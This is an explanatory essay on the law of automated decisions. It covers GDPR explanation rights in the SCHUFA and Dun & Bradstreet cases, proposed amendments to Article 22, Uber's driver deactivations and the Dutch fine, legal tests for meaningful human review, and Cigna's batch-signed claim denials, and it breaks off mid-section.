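Article 15 also lets anyone ask a company what data it holds about them. If the company takes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, its answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences the person should expect. A company that can deny having taken such a decision therefore escapes both the Article 22 restriction and the duty to explain.

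### Who decides when a bank follows a score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the result to banks and shops. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the assessment and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

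SCHUFA argued that it had taken no decision. If that was right, OQ had a right to an explanation only from the lender, which knew the score but not how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court wanted to close this gap. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case, reported that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly, as covering any act that can affect a person in several ways, including the calculation of her creditworthiness. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the prohibition applies even if the person does not object.

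An agency in SCHUFA's position then needs one of the three exceptions, and none fits easily. The contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller". The agency's own contract is with the lender, not the loan applicant, but this wording may leave room for it to rely on the contract the applicant wants with the lender. Consent counts only if the applicant was free to refuse it, which is doubtful when she needs the loan. The third exception is authorisation by national law. The Court had serious doubts about whether the German provision on credit scoring was a valid authorisation, but left the question to the German court.

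The ruling closes the gap, but its test is vague, because whether SCHUFA has taken a decision depends on what someone else does with its score. SCHUFA has decided if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not if the bank weighs the score against payslips and bank statements. Neither the applicant nor the agency can easily tell which of these a bank does. The Wisconsin justices faced a similar question in *Loomis* and had to rely on the sentencing judge's statement that the score had made no difference. A bank's use of scores is easier to check, because a regulator can go through its records of thousands of applications and count how often staff lent to people with low scores.

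### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority and eventually won. An Austrian court held, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment nor adequately explained why it could not.

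CK's victory did not get her an explanation. She had to go to the Vienna administrative court to enforce the decision, and that court did not know what exactly it should order the company to do. According to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, on the Swiss banking-law site CDBF (the title is translated, and "must not" means "need not"), the court thought she was entitled to information including the data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals, meaning the ranges within which different data count the same. For example, someone who has had a bank account for six years may get the same value as someone who has had one for ten.

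Finally, the court wanted a list of the scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Presumably she could then check whether the company had treated her like everyone else.

Before ordering any of this, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how far the right to "meaningful information" went. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025. It first compared the language versions of the GDPR, which it treated as complementary. The French version uses "useful" where the English uses "meaningful". The Court concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which software uses personal data to reach a specific result. It then looked at the GDPR's other rules on information, which require companies to be concise and use plain, intelligible language. Finally, it considered the purpose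 of the right, reasoning that a person who does not understand a decision cannot express her point of view or contest it, so the safeguards in Article 22 would be of little use without an explanation.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could read it, and neither is a detailed account of every step. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

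The words "actually applied" rule out a general leaflet on how credit scoring works. The rough outline SCHUFA gave OQ would probably be inadequate for the same reason.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its choice and weighting of data were trade secrets. The Court accepted that data protection is not an absolute right and that the company may have something to protect, but it did not let the company decide this itself. A company that invokes trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The person cannot be refused all information. Member states may not adopt a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The same procedure applies to protected data about third parties, so a court would also have to weigh the request for other people's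 scores.

If the Wisconsin Supreme Court had followed this procedure, its justices would have read the weights in COMPAS, even if Loomis never did. They would then have known whether the software compared him with other men or with everyone. The individual, however, has to rely on an authority's reading of a model that she may not see, and the authority needs staff who can understand it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out that consumers still have no direct entitlement to the weights, but describes the ruling as a first step in a field where agencies have long refused to disclose them.

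### Four explanations of one refusal

The Court let companies choose the form of the explanation, and the choice matters a great deal to the person receiving it. Suppose an agency scores customers on four facts, and a phone operator refuses anyone with fewer than 200 points. One applicant has the following record.

| Fact | Points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | under 1 year: 10; 1 to 3 years: 40; over 3 years: 80 | 8 months | 10 |
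| Age of oldest account | under 2 years: 20; 2 to 5 years: 50; over 5 years: 80 | 6 years | 80 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | none or one: 60; two or three: 35; more: 5 | three | 35 |
| Unpaid bills | none: 90; one: 30; more: 0 | one | 30 |

She has 155 points, 45 too few, so the operator refuses her. The agency attached the previous tenant's unpaid bill to her file because the address matched, and she does not know it is there.

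The agency could send her the formula:

score = address + account + applications + bills; refuse if score < 200

This is accurate but nearly useless to her, since it contains neither the points nor her data. If the agency added the whole table, she could redo the sum by hand and find the bill within a minute. The table contains the data, the formula, her values and the intervals, which is most of what the Vienna court had in mind. For a score this simple, it would be the best explanation, and she could take it to a consumer adviser. But the agency wants to keep the table secret, and if the score used 500 facts that affect one another, neither she nor the adviser would get far with it.

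Instead, the agency could send the applicant a list of factors: time at address, length of credit history, recent applications and unpaid bills. American lenders give rejected applicants something like this. The list would help her if it included what the agency has recorded about her. She would see the mistake if it said "unpaid bills: one", but if it gave only the names of the factors, she would probably guess that her recent move was the reason and not pursue it.

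A ranked list of contributions shows how much each fact counted. Measured against the highest possible points, she lost 70 for her address, 60 for the bill, 25 for the applications and nothing for her oldest account. The address comes first, so she would again blame the move. But the agency could also measure her against its average accepted customer, who might get 40 points for address, 50 for account, 50 for applications and 85 for bills. Then she loses 55 points for the bill, 30 for the address and 15 for the applications, and gains 30 for her old account, so the bill comes first. Both calculations are correct, and the order depends on the baseline the agency chose. In a learned model whose inputs affect one another, the contributions are also estimates, and different methods of estimating them can give different rankings.

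The smallest change that would have reversed the result might be removing the unpaid bill, which would have given her 215 points and a phone contract. This explanation would help her most in contesting the refusal. She would learn that the agency thinks she has an unpaid bill and that the bill caused the refusal, so she would know to get a letter from the company that issued it. The GDPR also gives her a right to have the record corrected.

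But it would help her only if the agency picked that change. If she had lived at her address for more than three years, she would have had 225 points, so the agency could truthfully write that she would have got the contract if she had not moved so recently. She would then wait more than two years for a remedy she could have had in a week. Fewer applications alone would have brought her only to 180, which was not enough, but fewer applications and a year at the address would have brought her to 210. Which successful change is the smallest depends on how one compares a month at an address with an unpaid bill, and the arithmetic does not determine that.

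A fair explanation would therefore give the data the agency recorded and every fact that, if different, would alone have reversed the result. The Court did not expressly require this much, but it follows from the purpose of the explanation, because a person can contest a decision only if she sees the fact that she can disprove. CDBF also favours explanations that show how different data would have changed the result. It cites *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a 2018 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, which proposed such explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

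The agency can find such changes without knowing why the model works, by changing one input, running the model again and seeing whether the result flips. This works for a neural network as well as for four rows of points, and a data protection authority can repeat the run to check whether the agency told the truth. The agency gives up some secrecy, because a competitor who collected enough of these letters could start to infer the points, but a single applicant would learn very little about the rest of the table.

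None of the four explanations would help her dispute how the points are assigned. Perhaps eight months at an address should not lower anyone's score by 70 points, especially if they rent and move for work. To argue this, she would need evidence of how well a recent move predicts unpaid phone bills, which the agency has. A regulator could demand that evidence and check it across all applicants, the kind of audit Huq prefers to individual appeals.

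### Did the GDPR promise an explanation?

Lawyers had argued for almost a decade about whether people had any right to such explanations. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in a short paper that the new GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions, which they thought would be awkward for some machine-learning methods. The phrase caught on quickly.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before it makes any decision, from explaining a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. They argued that the GDPR required only the general explanation.

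The text of the GDPR gave good support to the view that it contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Article 22 lists human intervention, the chance to give one's view and the chance to contest the decision as the minimum safeguards. An explanation of the decision reached appears only in recital 71. The European Parliament had wanted to include it in Article 22, but it was dropped during the negotiations. Articles 13, 14 and 15 also all use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Articles 13 and 14, a company must give this information at around the time it obtains someone's data, when there is usually no decision to explain. If the phrase means the same thing in Article 15, a person who asks after a refusal gets the same general description.

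Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least enable her to use her other rights under the GDPR. They also doubted that the system could be separated from the decision. The invented score supports this doubt. The table of points describes the system and does not mention any applicant, yet anyone who has the table and the applicant's record can work out that she got 155 points and why.

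In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, also published in 2017, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation mattered as much as both sides assumed. They argued that it was probably not the remedy people were looking for, because individuals rarely have the time or expertise to use it. They expected more from duties that make companies design and assess their systems properly.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling established that Article 15 contains a right to an explanation, that a person can use it after the decision, and that the explanation must cover how the company used their data to reach the result. The Court based the right on the purpose of the information Article 15 requires, so it did not matter that Article 22 contains no explicit right. The argument about timing also failed, although it was strong as a reading of the text alone.

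The Court partly agreed with Wachter and Mittelstadt. It accepted that people need not receive the algorithm, and its example of a good explanation is very close to the one they had proposed with Russell. Edwards and Veale's warning also still holds, because CK spent years in several courts over a contract worth €10 a month, and few people would do the same.

The ruling covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, so an applicant cannot rely on it if a bank employee really weighs the score against other evidence. CDBF expects the ruling to influence the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to some decisions based on high-risk systems, and the interpretation of a similar right in Swiss data protection law. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further. It gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation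 and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person takes the final decision. The directive would have helped OQ, but CK's phone contract was probably not credit, so she would still have needed the GDPR.

### The plan to rewrite Article 22

The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The package, which the Commission presented as simplification, included two changes to Article 22.

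The GDPR now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new text would instead allow such decisions only if one of the same three conditions holds. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". People would keep the right to human intervention.

*Beyond Simplification*, a paper by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects to both changes. It argues that the first turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, since both allow software to decide only if a condition is met, but courts may interpret them differently. Courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the Court of Justice relied on the present structure when it held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 is a prohibition.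 A company could use the new wording to argue for a more generous reading of the conditions.

The change to the contract exception matters more. In their guidelines on Article 22, the data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so a company that could use an effective and less intrusive method cannot rely on the exception. They accept that a very large number of applications can make automation necessary. A small phone operator with 30 applications a day would struggle to meet this standard, because an employee could read them. Under the Commission's text, it would no longer matter that an employee could make the decisions. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention would become a formality.

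The package would also have affected the right to an explanation by changing the rules on access requests. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A credit agency might well have argued that someone like CK, who wanted a phone contract, was asking about her score to overturn a refusal and not to protect her data, although the GDPR itself gives people the right to contest automated decisions. EDRi warns that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling.

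The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were unsure about this. By March 2026 they had dropped the change to Article 22 from a first compromise draft, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted this with approval. In April the change returned in a milder form. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that the new draft keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions, as several member states had demanded. The three exceptions would remain as they are in the GDPR, and the Commission's point about contracts would move to recital 38.

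The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again begins with the person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It sets out the three exceptions, the safeguards and the limit on sensitive data in a single article. Under recital 38, a company is not barred from leaving a decision to software just because a human could also make it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one. An operator could therefore still refuse the applicant by software alone, but if a score without her address worked just as well, it should use that score.

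The draft also narrowed the change to access requests. A company would have to show that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. This would have posed little risk to CK.

Critics who wanted more deregulation were unhappy too. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that the Council was trimming the law and adding to the recitals, which would give more power to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. In the April draft, for example, Article 22 uses the word "necessary" and recital 38 interprets it more loosely, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much weight to give the recital. The dispute over the right to an explanation began in much the same way, with a promise that appeared in a recital but not in the article, and the Court did not resolve it until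 2025.

*Guidance for further work* (Council of the EU, 1 June 2026) records that many delegations repeatedly criticised the lack of an impact assessment, especially for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights. In March, the heads of state and government had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of the year.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions Article 22 among the agreed changes to the GDPR. This is consistent with a text that keeps the article's structure, but it does not prove that the May wording is unchanged. The Council changed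 its mind on other points during the year. Its April draft had dropped a new article on using personal data for AI, but the agreed position contains one again, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and it must do so before negotiations with the Council can start. According to the privacy organisation noyb, cited by The Paypers, most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser rules, centre-left members want to keep the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the package. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the present Article 22 remains in force as the Court has interpreted it.

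## Uber's driver deactivations and what counts as a human decision

The right that CK won covers only decisions that software makes alone, so any company that lets software decide has a reason to show that a person was involved. Uber tried to show this when drivers it had removed from its app took it to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters.

### How drivers lost their accounts

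Uber's drivers get their passengers through an app. If Uber blocks a driver's account, which it calls deactivation, the driver earns nothing from Uber until the company unblocks it.

Some deactivations began with a suspicion of fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for fraud, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. A flag could lead to a temporary block. Uber said that two employees of its risk team in Kraków then examined the case, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both had to agree before Uber permanently removed a driver.

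Other deactivations were based on passengers' ratings of drivers. According to the Dutch data protection authority, a rating that was too low led to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal.

A rule can flag a detour by comparing the driver's route with the shortest one, but the comparison does not show the reason for the detour, such as a closed bridge or a passenger's request to stop at a pharmacy. An employee who sees only the route and the flag cannot tell the reason either, and a second employee looking at the same screen adds little. To find out, one of them has to check other information or ask the driver.

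### From a clear-cut case to a symbolic act

Four drivers sued after Uber told them that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. In its messages to three of them, Uber did not explain what they had allegedly done.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's employees had made the decisions to deactivate drivers, partly because the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team. In Dutch civil cases, an uncontested statement counts as proven. The court did order Uber to show two of the drivers the personal data behind its decision. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called the case "clear-cut", since a whole team had taken the decisions. They also noted that European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if employees rubber-stamp it.

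On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had good rules on paper. Its protocols required the risk team to look at facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. But the judges wanted evidence of what the team had done, and Uber gave them very little:

- It did not explain how the employees had influenced these particular decisions.
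- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had.
- It gave no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
- It offered no examples or figures for other drivers whom the team had spoken to after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to remove them.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023), so the decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22. Because the GDPR makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply, the drivers could win without a finding that the employees in Kraków had ignored the files, as long as Uber failed to prove otherwise. The sub-postmasters, by contrast, had to find the fault in Horizon themselves.

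The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, which he did not dispute, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible. An interview is a sensible sign to look for because it gives the reviewer facts that the software lacks, such as the closed bridge. But it does not prove that the reviewer made the decision, since an employee can listen to the driver and then simply do what the flag suggested.

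Since the three drivers' cases fell under Article 22, Uber also owed them an explanation. The court ordered it to disclose the factors behind the decisions and how much each factor generally counted. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade its checks, but the court found it disproportionate to refuse all information when Uber could have given part of it. The Court of Justice ruled similarly on trade secrets two years later in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to follow the April order, according to the drivers' union, ADCU.

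The fourth driver got no such explanation. The judges held that the right to information about a system's logic applies only to decisions that are solely automated. Metikoš (2023) argues in his commentary, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), that the English and French versions of the GDPR also allow a broader reading, and that the Austrian regulator had adopted one in 2020. He points out that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. On the court's reading, a single genuine conversation can remove a driver's right to learn how the software came to flag him, even though he may need that information most when trying to persuade a human reviewer.

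### Decisions too frequent to review

The same court ruled on the same day in two related cases, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola, in which drivers mostly wanted information. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the judges also treated Uber's system for setting fares as automated decision-making with considerable effects. A single fare matters little, but together the fares determine what a driver earns. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set fares and allocate trips, and Ola had to explain its "fraud probability scores".

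This reasoning extends the law to decisions that no employee could review one by one. Uber cannot have someone in Kraków approve each fare while the passenger waits. If Article 22 applies, Uber must either rely on one of the exceptions, such as necessity for the contract, or change the system.

The foundation WIE International is now testing this point in a Dutch class action. According to its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the action covers people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom. The foundation argues that Uber unlawfully sets their pay and allocates trips by software alone, and it wants Uber to stop and pay compensation. Its own economic consultants estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch data set earned less per hour as a result, with an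 average loss of €7,508 a year. For the British drivers in the data, the figures are 66.7 per cent and £5,337. These estimates are preliminary, and the foundation will have to show that the software caused the losses rather than, for example, a rise in the number of drivers.

### The fine of €824,990,000

A separate case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of a group of Uber drivers. The group numbered 171, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

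The Dutch data protection authority's decision, dated 17 August 2026, covers events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR by letting software block drivers suspected of fraud, and block or permanently remove drivers with low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber had also breached Article 13, which requires companies to inform people when collecting their data, because it did not tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for these two breaches, the second largest fine under the GDPR after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

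Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has yet ruled. The company says that it has never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that no driver permanently lost an account on that ground without human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. An Uber spokesperson told Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, that the policies were "discontinued years ago".

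Whether an employee removed the drivers with low ratings is a disputed fact that Uber should be able to settle from its own records, since its logs should record who removed them and when. Uber's argument about fraud is weaker than it sounds, because the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not proved its risk team's review was more than symbolic, at least for three drivers. Uber replied in 2023 that those rulings concerned only a few drivers from the UK whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

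The figure of 126, which makes the fine look large, covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone Uber temporarily blocked on suspicion of fraud. Neither Uber nor the regulator seems to have published how many people that was. Even a brief block can be expensive for someone who pays for a car by the week. The regulator agrees that Uber has stopped the practices. That does not make the earlier decisions lawful, though it may be a reason for a smaller fine.

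The regulator fined Uber about 1.85 per cent of its 2025 turnover, which was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €1.78 billion for Uber. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, Uber is still contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, that grew out of the same French complaint. Companies often get large GDPR fines reduced or annulled, so the final amount may be quite different.

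The appeal may not clarify the line between software that flags a case for a person and software whose recommendation is in effect the decision, although IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects it to. The regulator says nobody reviewed these cases, so the judges may only have to decide whether that is true. The 2023 ruling is more informative about the harder case, in which employees are present but do little.

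### Four legal tests

Legislators and regulators have tried to define the involvement that counts. The table compares what they require of the reviewer.

| Rules | Who reviews | With what information | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| European regulators' guidance on Article 22 | Someone competent to change the decision | All the relevant data | Authority to change the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI | The Act asks only for "meaningful" involvement; the guidance asks for a competent person | Under the guidance, all the available input data and any other relevant factors | Under the guidance, authority to go against the recommendation |
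| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Someone who knows how to interpret and use the software's output | The output and any other information relevant to the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human being must decide to suspend or remove a worker; staff who oversee the software need competence and training | No list, but the worker can discuss the facts with a contact person | Authority to override the software, with protection against dismissal for using it |

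The European guidance dates from 2018 and is still the usual starting point for courts and regulators. It also warns companies against inventing human involvement to escape Article 22. The Dutch authority published a more detailed draft for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, under the draft, reviewers should have real authority to overrule the software and should use it when a case calls for it. Most of the other requirements concern only what reviewers are able to do.

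In the UK, the new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not describe the reviewer any further, but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

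The more important British change lets companies leave most decisions to software if they provide safeguards. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a company can rely on its "legitimate interests", which EU law does not accept as a ground for such decisions. The company must tell people about the automated decisions and let them contest the result, including before a human reviewer. The law firm stresses that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK. A British company has less reason than a Dutch one to pretend that a person reviewed its decisions, since it can usually automate openly, but it could still do so to avoid providing the safeguards.

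The rules from California's privacy regulator took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Significant decisions include hiring, suspending and dismissing people and assigning them work, and the rules cover independent contractors as well as employees. Businesses must give notice before they use the technology, answer requests for information about it and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. But these duties apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business has none of them for a decision if a reviewer meets all three conditions in the table.

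Many duties in the Platform Work Directive apply to decisions that software supports as well as those it takes alone, so a platform cannot escape them by adding a reviewer. The directive's rules on algorithms protect self-employed drivers as well as employees. A driver whose account the platform blocks must receive written reasons by the day the block takes effect. The driver can also ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and IO+ reported in August that they were still doing so.

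The directive's wording does not allow software alone to suspend a driver, even briefly. This makes passengers less safe when a stranger is using a driver's account, because the software must wait for an employee before blocking it. A platform can reduce the delay by keeping reviewers on duty around the clock, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

### A reviewer who changes nothing

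Suppose a delivery company's software flags 1,000 couriers a month for fraud. The company hires a reviewer, trains her to interpret the flags, gives her access to every file and authorises her in writing to reject any flag. This arrangement satisfies the European guidance, and the company would have no obligations under the Californian rules on automated decisions.

The reviewer works 150 hours a month and has nine minutes per courier. To reject a flag she has to write a paragraph and explain it to her manager, while accepting one takes a click. Somebody will remember if she clears a thief, but nobody will hear about it if she removes an honest courier. After a few weeks she accepts almost every flag, though her employer never told her to and no document shows that anything is wrong. The Nevada plan for unemployment rulings would create much the same pressure.

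All the tests in the table share this weakness to some degree, because competence, information and authority describe only what a reviewer is able to do. A company can easily provide all three if it also makes sure that reviewers lack the time or motive to use them. The directive comes closest to dealing with motive, since it protects staff from dismissal for overriding the software, but that protection does not reduce their caseload.

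Stricter wording would probably not solve this. If a law required reviewers to consider each case "genuinely" or "independently", the company would add the word to its protocol. Uber's protocols already told the risk team to look beyond the software. The Court of Appeal made more progress by asking for evidence of the team's work. If a company keeps records of its reviews, they can either provide that evidence or show that the reviews were inadequate.

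The most obvious record to ask for is the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. A company whose reviewers have accepted all of 20,000 flags needs to explain why, because they may be approving them automatically. Idaho's old reviews of care budgets would not have raised that suspicion, because most of them led to an increase.

But a low rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the reviewer at the delivery company rejects 10 of the 1,000 flags, an override rate of 1 per cent. If only those 10 flags were wrong, she made no mistakes. If 60 were wrong and she caught 6 of them, she removed 54 honest couriers and cleared 4 dishonest ones.

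Someone has to check her work to tell these cases apart. A colleague could take a random 100 of the 990 couriers she removed and decide afresh whether each should have been removed, with the courier's account of what happened but without seeing the flag or her conclusion. The colleague should find no honest couriers in the first case and about five in the second. The company could also slip the files of a few couriers it knows are innocent into her queue and count how many she clears.

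Very short review times are a useful warning sign. Nobody can read a month of trips in 20 seconds, so if most reviews take that long, the reviewers are not reading the records. A long review proves less, because the reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. The order of events is harder to dispute. If the log shows that the account closed at 14:02 and an employee first opened the file at 16:30, the software made the decision, whatever the employee thought later. Checking the order would help settle Uber's dispute with the Dutch regulator about drivers with low ratings.

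Written reasons show what evidence the reviewer used. A note that reads "Fraud confirmed" only repeats the software's flag, but "The driver sent a photograph of the closed bridge, and the city's traffic notices confirm it" includes evidence that could not have come from the flag. An inspector can read 50 such notes in an afternoon, looking for sentences that recur word for word and for facts that the software did not have. Generative AI has made this check less reliable, since software can now write a different, plausible paragraph for every file. The inspector should therefore compare the notes with the logs that show which documents the reviewer opened and whether she contacted the driver.

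Companies will adapt if regulators rely on any single figure. If regulators set a minimum override rate of 5 per cent, for example, a company could tell its staff to clear every twentieth courier, regardless of guilt. The figures are most useful as a reason to examine the files, which provide the evidence.

A removed driver cannot do any of this alone, because the company holds the records and his own file contains nothing about the other 999. A data protection authority can demand the records, and a company that fails to produce them in court may lose, as Uber did. The Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by their software affect workers. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and share the results with them. The directive does not mention override rates or review times, but the representatives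 could ask for both.

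## American health insurers and doctors who sign automated denials

Early in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial they signed through a system called PxDx. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's policies also promised that a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims, would judge whether care was medically necessary. Patients and insurers have since been arguing in court about whether signing a denial counts as reviewing the claim.

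### How PxDx sorted claims

Cigna's claims software was called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A claim carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's condition. The software checked the two codes against Cigna's list of the conditions for which it would pay for each procedure. Cigna paid matching claims automatically. The software marked the others for refusal and sent them to a medical director, who signed the refusals in batches.

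ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system in March 2023, drawing on internal records and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who needed about 10 seconds for 50 claims. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or roughly five years of full-time work at five minutes each. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

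The system saved money only because the doctors did not open the files. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna used to pay for them without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, and it did so after officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review of each claim would probably have cost more than it saved.

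Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 because his bones hurt. It showed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test is how a deficiency is detected. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case, but that did not help van Terheyden, who needed a reviewer free to question Cigna's criterion.

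Cigna disputes much of this account. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it has used the process to help pay for high-volume, low-cost tests. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers say that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. They call the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but do not give another.

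Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a reviewer can see that the codes do not match without reading the patient's full history, and many of the refusals may have been correct under the policy. But this implies that the decisions needed no medical judgement, and Cigna had promised its members that a doctor would use medical judgement in making them.

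### A doctor who pushes the button

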